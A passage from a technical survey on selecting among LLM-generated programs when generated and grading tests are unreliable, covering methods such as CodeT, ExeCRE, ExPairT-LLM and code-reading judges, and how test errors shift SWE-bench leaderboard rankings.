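A high ratio doesn't make a score accurate. If one of these two programs is correct and the other fails on a rare input, the soft measure gives the wrong program 90% of the support it would get if it were correct. With enough tests, the hard measure would distinguish them.

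The study covers seven open-weight models, but it compares selection methods for only three of them, on three benchmarks of short programs. The soft version of CodeT usually did better than the original. With GPT-OSS-120B on quantum-programming tasks, it raised CodeT's score from 51.3% to 54.1%. Soft MaxPass matched that score, so counting similar programs as well as passed tests brought no benefit there. With the same model on the hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, a random choice scored 37.2%, ordinary CodeT 37.3%, and soft CodeT 38.2%.

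### Comparing outputs without expected answers

A generated test often has a useful input but a wrong expected output. Some methods therefore ignore the expected output and compare what the programs return. AlphaCode grouped programs this way, and *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for inputs on which the programs return different outputs.

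Their method first removes every program that fails the examples in the task description. It then uses symbolic execution, which follows a program's branches with variables in place of concrete values, to look for a valid input on which two programs give different outputs. If the search finds none within its time limit, the method puts the two programs in the same group. It then returns a program from the largest group.

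In one LiveCodeBench task, all ten candidates passed the examples. The search found an input, the list [0, 0, −1], for which one returned 0 and another returned 1. It ended with four groups, and all seven programs in the largest were correct.

With ten candidates per task, this method raised average accuracy across seven models from 75.4% for a single program to 82.6% on HumanEval+, and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. CodeT averaged 79.3% and 61.1%, respectively. Part of the advantage probably comes from the examples in the task description, which are evidence from outside the model. Cho and colleagues say that agreement does not guarantee correctness, since a model that misreads a task can write many programs with the same wrong behaviour.

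Choosing the largest group of programs that agree gives every program one vote. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much each program's vote should count. It adapts a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining several annotators' labels of the same items when the correct labels are unknown.

ExeCRE runs the programs on up to about 1,000 random inputs. For each input, it marks a program 1 if its output matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that either the majority or the minority is reliable on each input, and that each program has its own error rates. The method starts with a guess about which side is reliable on each input. It then alternates between estimating the error rates from that guess and using them to revise it, until the results settle.

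A program that rarely errs gets more weight. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, one program that is right 95% of the time outweighs seven that are right 60% of the time, because log(0.95/0.05) is 2.94 and 7 × log(0.6/0.4) is 2.84.

Dong and colleagues use the most reliable program to build tests, and a model then uses the test results to correct its own code. With GPT-5.2 on 182 LiveCodeBench problems, feedback wrongly criticised correct code in an average of 14.0 cases, down from 113.2 with an earlier method.

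ExeCRE allows for the majority being wrong, but it assumes that programs err independently once it is settled which side is reliable. It therefore treats agreement among six programs with the same bug as independent confirmation on every input. Swapping "majority" and "minority" throughout the formula, and changing the error rates to match, also leaves the likelihood unchanged. The method needs a further assumption to tell the two cases apart, such as that most programs are right more often than not.

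### Do correct programs agree, and do mistakes scatter?

Cai's data allow a direct check of the first half of the premise. In 571 of the CoSPlay matrices, at least one candidate passed all the available hidden tests. In 156 of these, at least two such candidates had different rows in the pass matrix. B4's first assumption rules this out for correct programs. But each task had only one to eight hidden tests, so some of these candidates are probably wrong, and 156 probably overstates how often correct programs disagree.

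Even rare disagreements matter when there are many tests. If two correct programs get different results on 1% of independent tests, the chance that they agree on every test is 37% with 100 tests but less than 1% with 500. This may explain why studies rank CodeT differently. It beat MaxPass in all 13 comparisons by Chen, Hong and colleagues, who used at most 100 tests per task, but lost on HumanEval when Sun and colleagues used about 500. The models also differed, so the number of tests may not be the only reason.

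Codex's results on the APPS competition problems contradict the other half of the premise, that wrong programs disagree with one another. Choosing from the largest group of agreeing programs was right 3.1% of the time, less than half as often as choosing at random. Some of these groups may consist of programs that crash and so fail every test. CodeT gives such a group zero points, which helps explain why it did much better.

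Other groups of wrong programs pass many tests because the tests contain the same mistake. The experiments on buggy code showed that models make the same mistakes in programs and tests. On the 14 MBPP tasks with the most misleading tests, none of the methods that Sun and colleagues examined in detail chose a correct program more than once.

### Two stories that fit the same table

The earlier example of counting the days between two dates shows why these failures are hard to fix. The task says "counting both", but a model often overlooks this. Suppose it writes ten programs, of which six overlook the phrase, and ten tests, of which six overlook it too. Every program then passes exactly the tests that share its reading:

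| | Six tests that overlook the phrase | Four tests that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Six wrong programs | all pass | all fail |
| Four correct programs | all fail | all pass |

MaxPass gives the wrong programs six points each and the correct ones four. CodeT gives the wrong group 36 points and the correct group 16. B4 also ranks the wrong group first, because it is larger and, if assumed correct, implies fewer passes on wrong tests. The two groups have nothing in common, and the soft versions choose the larger one. ACES gives the correct tests no weight, because the six wrong tests agree perfectly with the rest of the tests and the four correct ones contradict them. The programs given to ExeCRE would include six wrong ones that return the same output every time.

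Suppose the task had not contained the phrase, and the other four programs and four tests had added it by mistake. The table would be identical, but the six programs would be correct. The two cases differ only in the task description, which none of these calculations use. Any rule that uses only the table and chooses correctly in one case must choose wrongly in the other.

Cai proves a similar result for random pass matrices with two tests. In one case, both tests are correct, 96% of the programs are correct, and each wrong program passes each test half the time. In the other, both tests are wrong, about 1% of the programs are correct, and each wrong program passes each test 99% of the time. Both cases produce the same results: 97% of programs pass both tests, 1% pass only the first, 1% pass only the second, and 1% pass neither.

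A program that passes both tests is almost certainly correct in the first situation and certainly wrong in the second. For any selection rule that uses only the pass matrix, the success rates in the two situations add up to at most 99%, so no such rule can guarantee more than about 49% in both, however many programs the model writes. B4's standard settings give the second situation a very low probability, since wrong programs would have to pass wrong tests nearly every time. This is usually reasonable, but the second situation does occur when a model consistently misreads a task.

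Menet and colleagues tried to measure how much a system loses when it doesn't know exactly what a task requires. They had models revise their programs using results from either the official tests or the models' own tests. Final accuracy with the official tests was 30.7 percentage points higher on BigCodeBench's hardest tasks and 16.1 points higher on the quantum-programming tasks, but about the same on LeetCode problems, whose descriptions include examples. On SWE-bench Verified, where they tested MiniMax-M2.7, the gap was 5.3 points. These gaps also include the effect of ordinary mistakes in the models' tests, and a model given the official results can fit its program to the tests that will grade it.

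Examples from the task description can show which of two readings is correct. *BACE* updates its confidence in programs and tests together. When a group of programs fails such an example, it lowers its confidence in both the programs and the generated tests that support them, even if there are many such tests. In the date task, a single example giving five days for 1 March to 5 March would eliminate all six wrong programs.

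## What further evidence can separate candidates that all pass?

When several candidates pass every available test, or when the leading one looks doubtful, a selector needs evidence that the pass matrix doesn't contain. In the example of counting the days between two dates, the table couldn't show whether the task said "counting both". The selector can run the programs on new inputs, analyse their code or have a model read it. It can also return nothing. Each of these steps can leave a wrong program in place or reject a correct one.

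### Inputs that split two programs

Two programs that pass the same tests may still return different outputs on some other input. A system can search for such an input without knowing the right answer, by running both programs and comparing their outputs.

S* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a system for solving contest problems, chooses among 16 programs by comparing their outputs on model-written inputs. It first revises each program for up to two rounds using the example tests in the problem statement. Many of the revised programs pass those tests, so S* needs further evidence to separate them. A model writes new inputs without expected outputs, and S* groups the programs that return the same outputs. For each pair of groups, S* gives the model one program from each, and the model writes inputs meant to make the two differ. S* runs both programs on these inputs and gives the model the results,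 and the model picks the better program. S* takes its answer from the group that wins the most comparisons.

To test this selection step, Li, Cao and colleagues had four models write eight programs for each LiveCodeBench problem. Picking at random among the programs that passed the examples was right 53.8% of the time on average. A model that read and compared the programs was right 55.7% of the time, and S* was right 57.5% of the time. For selection with generated tests, the researchers report an average of 53.1% and conclude that the tests didn't help, but the four scores in their paper average 55.3%, slightly better than random picking. Differences of about two points are weak evidence, because the researchers ran the experiment only once, on the same problems they had used to choose their settings.

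*ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) separates the search for inputs on which programs disagree from the choice between their outputs. In one example, four candidates meant to return the length of a string return 6, 6, 5 and 4 for "Banana". A model compares these outputs two at a time and picks 6. Two programs remain, one correct and one that always returns 6. The system prompts the model to check whether they are equivalent, and the model proposes "Apple" as an input that separates them. The system runs both programs on it, gets 5 and 6, and has the model choose again. It stops when the model finds no further difference within the winning group.

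### Finding a disagreement and settling it

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen measured both steps on HumanEval using OpenAI's o1-mini. When comparing a correct program with a wrong one, o1-mini found a distinguishing input 72% of the time for programs by Code Llama and 61% for programs by DeepSeek-Coder. It chose the right output 87% and 96% of the time, respectively.

Finding an input on which the programs disagree is still easier to do reliably than choosing the correct output. Running the programs shows whether a proposed input separates them, and if it doesn't, the system can try another. Checking a choice between two outputs requires the correct output, which the system doesn't have.

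Suppose one correct and one wrong program are tied, and the system picks at random if it finds no disagreement between them. With the DeepSeek-Coder figures, a single search leads to the correct program 78% of the time. Three independent searches would find a disagreement 94% of the time and raise the rate of correct picks to 93%. Further searches could only bring that rate closer to 96%, which is how often the model chooses the right output.

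Asking the model to choose again helps less, because it is likely to misread the task the same way again. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen assume in their proofs that the model's answers are independent because it has no memory of earlier queries, but separate queries can still produce the same misreading. The tournament does protect against scattered mistakes, because the correct group can lose a comparison and still win overall.

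The model's choice between outputs contributed more to the results than the search for further differences. On HumanEval, accuracy fell by 24.6 percentage points when the system picked the largest group instead of letting the model choose, and by 7.7 points when it stopped searching.

Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, ExPairT-LLM chose a correct program 13.0 percentage points more often than B4 and 16.6 points more often than CodeT. The comparison favours ExPairT-LLM because it could consult o1-mini, while the other two methods used the generated tests from the original B4 experiments. A second experiment removes this advantage by having the same model write the candidates and answer the questions. On LiveCodeBench, o1-mini's accuracy then rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The tournament picks a winner even when every candidate is wrong, but the study leaves out those tasks, as well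 as tasks on which every candidate was correct, so its scores aren't comparable with ordinary pass@1.

With 25 candidates, the method used 25.7 questions per task on average, far below the maximum of 600. The number depends mainly on how many different behaviours the candidates have. The method suits functions that always return the same output for the same input, but not programs that update a database or give random results.

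### An agent that searches for hard inputs

Contest programs often differ only on unusual inputs that a random generator seldom produces. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to find such inputs. Their agent reads a problem and two programs, runs code over several turns, then writes a short program that generates an input. In training, it earned 1 point if the two outputs differed, 0 if they matched and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules. The penalty matters because two correct programs may behave differently on an invalid input.

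The system runs every candidate on each input and gives a point to those that produce the most common output. It then selects the candidate with the most points, so the agent doesn't need to decide which output is right. The next table shows the accuracy for programs by two Qwen3 models, with 64 candidates and 512 inputs per problem.

| Benchmark | 30B model: random choice | 30B: random inputs | 30B: agent's inputs | 235B model: random choice | 235B: random inputs | 235B: agent's inputs |
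|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 75.4% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 70.4% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% | 23.6% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| Codeforces | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 39.7% | 45.4% | 50.9% |

Random inputs account for about three fifths of the total gain, and the agent adds between 0.8 and 6.3 percentage points. The extra accuracy takes a lot of compute, since each of the 512 inputs requires its own agent session. Training helped more than size did. With 64 inputs on LiveCodeBench, the trained 30B agent reached 82.4%, while an untrained 235B model in the same role reached 79.5%.

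Better test inputs can't correct a majority of candidates that share a misreading, as in the date example. A model that sees the task and must choose between "4 days" and "5 days" for 1 March to 5 March at least has another chance to account for the phrase "counting both".

Ma and colleagues also used the agent to examine programs that a benchmark had accepted. In one problem, a program must repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list so as to maximise the total of the pairs' differences. For the list [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96], one accepted program returned 159 and another 167. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 gives 21 + 61 + 77 = 159. The rules allow only 14 ways to pair the numbers, and none gives more than 159. The program that returned 167 had ignored the requirement that the numbers be neighbours. A short calculation is enough to settle the disagreement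 for this list, but settling it for a longer list would require a correct solution to the problem.

### Equivalence without sampled tests

Cho and colleagues' symbolic grouping method can find rare differences between programs that random inputs miss. It allows 15 seconds for each comparison and about 4 seconds for each path through the code. When time runs out, it treats the programs as equivalent, although they may differ on a path the search never reached.

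The grouping can therefore merge a wrong program with a correct one. It can also separate two correct programs if the search uses an input that the task doesn't allow. Cho and colleagues checked pairs with at least one correct program against the benchmark's verdicts and found that the grouping was right for 90.0% of pairs on HumanEval+ and 86.8% on LiveCodeBench. With ten candidates on LiveCodeBench, adding the stated input limits to the search raised this figure from 72.1% to 86.6%, but the accuracy of the final choice barely changed. Splitting a group of correct programs doesn't harm the final choice as long as one part is still the largest group.

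The order of the comparisons also matters, because the method saves time by comparing each new program with only one representative of each group. It may then return a wrong representative from a group that also contains correct programs. Among 8,969 cases with at least two correct candidates, the largest group consisted mostly of wrong programs or had a wrong representative in 505 (5.6%). Without the example tests from the task description, the number of LiveCodeBench tasks whose largest group was mostly wrong rose from 78 to 151, and accuracy fell by 4 percentage points.

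The search needs no further calls to a language model. With ten candidates per task, searching one model's LiveCodeBench programs took about 2,600 seconds of ordinary processor time, whereas writing tests for CodeT took about 41,000 seconds on a data-centre chip. Ouyang and Chen (2026) also avoid further model calls in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*. They group programs by how they behave on inputs from fuzzing, which repeatedly alters inputs to reach new parts of the code.

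### Judges that read the code

A model can also judge a program by reading it. This takes less setup than running a large software project, but weak judges improve the choice little. When each of the seven models in the study by Cho and colleagues picked the best of its own ten candidates, average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on both HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench.

A judge can even do worse than a random choice. Ma and colleagues used a general-purpose reward model to choose among Codeforces programs written by the 235B model. With eight candidates, accuracy was 39.7%, the same as for a random choice, but with 64 it fell to 34.4%. The system returns the program with the highest score, and a larger pool gives the judge more chances to overrate a wrong program.

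Judges trained on software repositories do better, especially together with tests. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, had a 32B model write 26 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task and compared two ways of choosing among them:

- An agent explored the repository and wrote new tests. The system kept the patches that passed the most existing tests and ranked them by how many of the new ones they passed.
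- A 14B model read the task, the patch and the record of how the coding agent had produced it, then answered "YES" or "NO". The score was the probability of "YES" relative to both answers.

A single patch was right 34.4% of the time, and 64.4% of tasks had at least one correct patch among the 26. Tests alone and the judge alone each levelled off at 42% to 43%, gaining roughly a quarter of the possible improvement. Together they reached 51%, gaining more than half.

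The combination probably worked because the two methods erred for different reasons. The tests often gave correct and wrong patches the same score. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also lists "test toxicity", in which tests pass wrong patches and fail correct ones, among the weaknesses of running tests. The judge separated patches better, but it paid attention to style and to the coding agent's recorded thoughts. A confident explanation could therefore raise a wrong patch's score from the judge, but it would not affect a test.

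Later judges did well without tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a 30B judge and used it to choose among 32 attempts per task. This raised the score of Qwen3-Coder-Flash on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Some judges trained on too little data (fewer than 5,000 examples) became less accurate as the number of candidates grew, because a single wrong patch with a very high score can be chosen over correct ones.

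These judges were trained on test results, however. Shum and colleagues labelled an attempt as successful if it passed the tests supplied with its task, so when a test rejected a correct patch, the judge was trained to reject it too. SWE-bench Verified also grades with tests, so the higher scores don't show whether the judge can recognise a false failure. The problem is plainer in *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), where an agent reads a patch and its tests and predicts whether the patch will pass. Perfect predictions would make running the tests unnecessary but would repeat all their errors.

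Judges can score each candidate separately or compare candidates with one another. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that comparisons take more calls than separate scores but don't require a score to mean the same thing for every candidate. Combining a judge with generated tests takes more computation, and *LatentSift* (2026) aims to reduce the number of tokens such systems use without lowering the share of tasks they solve.

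### Returning nothing

A system can also return "I don't know" when its confidence in a program is below a threshold. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, set the threshold to limit the share of returned programs that are wrong. By default, they measure confidence as the average log-probability that the model gave to the program's tokens.

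To set the threshold, they need a calibration set of tasks with reference programs. They fuzz each reference program to obtain tests, run the model's programs on them, and look for the lowest threshold that satisfies

ε + U(k, m) ≤ the chosen limit.

Here m programs score above the threshold and k of them fail. U is an upper confidence limit on the true failure rate, and ε, usually 5%, allows for mistakes in judging programs by a finite number of tests. If no threshold meets the chosen limit, the method returns the lowest limit it can guarantee.

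A small calibration set weakens the method's guarantee. Suppose the set has 256 tasks and the guarantee must hold with 90% confidence. If 20 programs score above the threshold and none fails, U is still 20%, so the method can guarantee only that at most 25% of returned programs are wrong. With 50 such programs and no failures, it could guarantee at most 13%.

The guarantee assumes that the user's tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and that the reference programs are right. It applies to returned programs as a group, so the error rate on one kind of task may be much higher. By default, a program counts as correct if it passes at least 65% of the tests that fuzzing would produce. This leniency seems to have made little difference on APPS, where 22.4% of the returned programs were wrong by the lenient definition and 22.7% by ordinary pass@1.

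The better a system's score separates correct programs from wrong ones, the more tasks the system can answer. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines three signals: the model's uncertainty at its five least certain tokens, the agreement among ten plans it writes in plain language, and the share of the model's own tests that the program passes. On average across five models, a correct program scored higher than a wrong one 77.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the best earlier method. The scores only rank programs, so a system would still need labelled tasks to choose a threshold.

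Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, need no reference programs. They define a model's incoherence I on a task as the probability that two programs it writes independently return different outputs on a random input. Its error E is the probability that one such program returns a wrong output. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so the probability of a disagreement can't exceed the sum of their two error probabilities:

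I ≤ 2E, and therefore E ≥ I/2.

If a model misreads the date task 60% of the time, two of its programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. The bound then puts its error rate at 24% or more, although the true rate is 60%. If the model misread the task every time, the incoherence would be zero and the error rate 100%. Disagreement is therefore a reason to withhold an answer, though this check misses errors that all the programs share.

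The bound assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. If the task doesn't specify the result for an empty list, two acceptable programs can return different outputs, and the method will report an error where there is none. Invalid inputs can cause the same false alarm.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models with ten programs per task. Disagreement flagged 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model's programs made any detected error. These figures count tasks, although the paper's summary describes the result as finding about two thirds of incorrect programs. On MBPP tasks without disagreement, 19% of outputs were still wrong on average, compared with 30% over all tasks. With GPT-4o, generating 50 programs per task instead of ten raised the share of flagged tasks from 72% to 81% but increased the cost from $9 to $44. The bound can support a decision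 to withhold an answer, but it doesn't indicate which candidate to return.

### Which errors do these methods remove?

A method that examines only the candidates that passed the tests can't undo a false failure, in which a bad test rejects a correct program. ExPairT-LLM and the agentic verifier can work with all the candidates and never use an expected output, so a wrong expected output can't make them reject a correct program. They can still reject one by choosing the wrong output.

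| Method | Effect on false passes | Effect on false failures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing inputs, with a model choosing the output | Removes them if the search succeeds and the model chooses correctly | Avoids wrong expected outputs, but a wrong choice rejects correct programs | Model calls for each pair of behaviours |
| Distinguishing inputs or symbolic grouping, with a majority vote | Removes rare mistakes but keeps common ones | Rejects correct programs if the majority is wrong | Agent sessions or processor time |
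| Judge that reads the code | Removes some that tests miss, but adds others by overrating wrong programs | Can restore correct programs if it scores those that failed, but may have learned the tests' mistakes | Training and reading long records |
| Returning nothing | Withholds some wrong programs | Withholds correct programs too | Unanswered tasks |

Of these methods, the one that most clearly reduces false passes is a search for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs. If the task has only one right answer, any disagreement on a valid input means that at least one candidate is wrong. Majority voting still selects a wrong program when the candidates share a misreading of the task, and a judge trained on test results may do the same when the tests are unfair.

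Returning nothing can do more harm than good if the score is weak. With GPT-4o on APPS, selective generation reduced the share of returned programs that were wrong from 43.1% to 22.4%, but it answered only 33.7% of the tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would withhold about 356 wrong programs and 307 correct ones. Using the earlier measure of harm, this is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong program is at least 0.86 times the benefit of a correct one.

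Jeong and colleagues also tried a better score, which gives equal weight to the model's log-probability and the share of held-out tests that a program passes. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on HumanEval, using this score would withhold about 218 wrong programs per 1,000 tasks and only about 4 correct ones. But those tests came from fuzzing a reference program, and a user who needs the program written doesn't have one.

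## How can selection methods be compared when the grading tests are wrong too?

Researchers score a selection method by running the programs it returns on a grading suite. That suite can also pass wrong programs and fail correct ones, which changes the methods' scores and sometimes their ranking.

### Grading with the tests that chose the program

If a study selects and grades programs with the same suite, it counts every false pass it selects as a success. For example, with the earlier suite (α = 0.95, β = 0.20) and a task on which 5% of candidates are correct, at least one of ten candidates passes 93% of the time. The study would therefore report a success rate of 93%, when the true rate is 19%.

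Stroebl and colleagues graded programs with the extended test suites. They point out that if they had used the original tests for both selection and grading, they would not have seen the differences they found between weak and strong models.

Hiding the code of the grading tests isn't enough if the system still learns their results. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a test as visible whenever its result influences the choice of candidate. They describe an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which a system revised its patches after seeing their results on generated tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches passing the generated tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number that also passed the benchmark's withheld tests rose only from 179 to 187. Grading with the generated tests would have shown 22 extra successes from the revision instead of 8. With GPT-4o, the figures were 22 and 9.

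### How grading errors change a score

Let q be a method's true accuracy, the share of tasks on which it returns a correct program. If α and β now describe the grading suite, the expected score is

observed score = αq + β(1 − q).

With α = 0.95 and β = 0.20, a method that is right 50% of the time scores 57.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 87.5%. False passes and false failures cancel when the method's true accuracy q equals β/(β + 1 − α), which is 80% here. The score is too high when q is below that point and too low when q is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for language models that grade answers.

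If two methods with accuracies q₁ and q₂ face the same error rates, the difference between their scores is

(α − β)(q₁ − q₂).

The gap shrinks, but the better method stays ahead as long as α is larger than β. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so if α − β is 0.5, a study needs roughly four times as many tasks to detect the same true difference.

The order can flip if the error rates differ:

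| | True accuracy | α | β | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Method B | 55% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 54% |

Different selectors can have different error rates on the same grading suite. Correct programs are more likely to pass a strict suite if they resemble the developers' own solution, so a selector that tends to return such programs gets a higher α. β also depends on which wrong programs a selector returns. Suppose 80% of the wrong candidates have an obvious bug that the grading suite always catches, and 20% have a rare one that it catches half the time. For a random choice, β is 0.10. If a selector filters out every program with an obvious bug, its wrong choices all have the rare one, so its β is 0.50. If the random choice is right 40% of the time, the selector is right 60% of the time and every correct program passes, they score 46% and 80%. The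 selector's true lead is 20 points, but the grading suite shows a lead of 34.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports real data in which graders ranked two models in the wrong order. Two language models graded answers to biology exam questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one grader scored it 12.7 points lower and the other 11.5 points lower. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. These graders read answers instead of running tests, but the formula for the score is the same.

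### Correcting the score

If α and β are known, solving the formula for q recovers the true accuracy:

q = (observed score − β) / (α − β).

For method B, this gives (0.54 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.55. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

To estimate α and β, researchers need a sample of returned programs that people have reviewed, including some that failed the grading suite. The correct programs in the sample give α, and the wrong ones give β. Reviewing only the programs that passed shows what fraction of them are correct but can't reveal false failures. If reviewers sample failures more heavily than passes, they have to weight the results to match the proportions of passes and failures in the method's actual output.

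The corrected figure is uncertain because both the benchmark and the reviewed sample are limited. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, which can be written as

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − q)² · β(1 − β)/m₀ + q² · α(1 − α)/m₁] / (α − β)²,

where s is the observed score, n is the number of tasks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct programs in the reviewed sample. Suppose method B has 500 tasks and reviewers label 100 programs of each kind. Its accuracy is then 55%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 labels of each kind, the margin is still about 6 points, because 500 tasks are a small sample too.

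Reviewers can also use the formula to choose which programs to label. If a method is right 80% of the time, an error in α changes the corrected score four times as much as an equal error in β, so they should label more correct programs than wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two.

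With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, applied it to film data with only three labelled negatives, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Each method also needs its own error rates. If researchers average the rates of methods A and B and apply the averages (α = 0.85, β = 0.075) to both, the corrected accuracies are 55% for A and 60% for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from four points to five.

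The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology data. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates moved Gemma from about 12 points behind to 33 points behind with one grader and 22 with the other. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but gave intervals about 100 points wide or wider. Another method, PPI++, starts from the accuracy in each model's labelled sample and uses the grader's scores only to refine it. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but the estimated lead was about three times the true one. When a grader barely separates right from wrong, reviewing more outputs directly is a better use of effort than a more elaborate correction.

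### Do rankings survive stronger tests?

In the EvalPlus study, adding tests to HumanEval, a function-level benchmark, changed the ranking of the 26 models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review, concludes that the original ranking partly reflected which wrong programs happened to pass the sparse tests.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did the same for SWE-bench. It uses GPT-4o to write extra tests for a project, then runs them on the developers' patch and on generated patches that had passed the original tests. Two researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test had missing values in both, so a patch that crashed when only x had missing values still passed.

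The new tests and the repairs to the program that reads the test logs exposed 176 wrongly passed patches on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. Positions changed for 18 of 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of 45 on the Verified one (24.4%). At the top of the Verified leaderboard, Amazon Q Developer had led devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, but both fell to 53.6%. Most moves were small, and no agent on the Lite leaderboard moved more than three places.

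*SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified much more aggressively, in two stages. First, GPT-5 wrote new tests from the issue, the developers' patch and the original tests. The system asked for more tests wherever the existing ones didn't run code that the patch affects. In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote altered versions of the developers' patch that were meant to be wrong but still pass the original tests. The system took a majority vote of three model judgements to decide whether each version behaved differently from the developers' patch. It then added a test to reject any wrong version that passed the strengthened suite, and loosened any test that rejected an equivalent version.

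The new suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 agents. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and all 30 changed position. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The rank correlation between the old and new orders, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.82.

The number of agents that change position is a poor measure of how much a ranking changed. When SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on the same 30 agents, scores fell by 0.7 points on average and the rank correlation was 0.98, yet 24 agents changed position. Their original scores were so close, between 70.4% and 78.8%, that rejecting a few patches reordered them.

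The SWE-ABS tests had far less effect on the order of agents whose original scores were widely spread. Among 29 models run in the same simple agent program, with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%, none moved more than three places, and the published ranks before and after have a correlation of 0.99. Selectors' scores often differ by only a few points, so comparisons of selectors usually resemble the top 30, where scores were close together.

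The drops also varied between agents. With the SWE-ABS tests, OpenHands with GPT-5 fell from 71.8% to 61.2%, while an early version of Warp, another coding agent, fell from 71.0% to 52.6%. If most of the rejections were right, a much larger share of Warp's original passes were false than of OpenHands's.

### Stronger tests can be wrong too

SWE-ABS had to correct new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) because the tests depended on details of the developers' patches. The main results include these corrections. The paper calls the 10.6% a false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks whose tests needed correction. The share of correct patches that the suite rejects could be higher or lower.

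Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 and the average drop to 11.2 points. The rank correlation rises to 0.86, and 25 agents still change position. The main conclusion therefore holds without the repaired tests, although they account for almost a quarter of the rejections.

The researchers also read 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They put 47 under faulty logic and 35 under incomplete fixes, but had no category for correct patches. Some rejections are debatable. In the paper's main example, the issue is a request to change how Django's database client passes a password. The new test supplies a password that isn't a string, such as a number, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it to one. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords.

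*Probe to Generate* re-graded ten leading agents with a similar method, also based on altered versions of the developers' patch. The agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points. The researchers read 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged all 66 wrong. The next table compares seven agents that both studies graded and listed with the same original score.

| Agent | Original score | SWE-ABS tests | *Probe to Generate* tests |
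|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| EPAM AI with Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 68.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| TRAE | 75.2% | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 60.4% | 67.8% |

TRAE ranks last on both suites, but the top agent depends on the suite. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code scores one point higher than live-SWE-agent on one suite and 3.2 points lower on the other.

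*Probe to Generate* also ran UTBoost on its ten agents. UTBoost rejected 129 passing patches, but only 14 were among the 329 that the new method rejected. Two random selections of these sizes from the agents' roughly 3,850 passing patches would share about 11. The two methods evidently catch different mistakes, so a patch that passes one strengthened suite may still be wrong.

### What project maintainers accept

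METR's March 2026 study compared test results with the decisions of four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted patches that failed as rejected.

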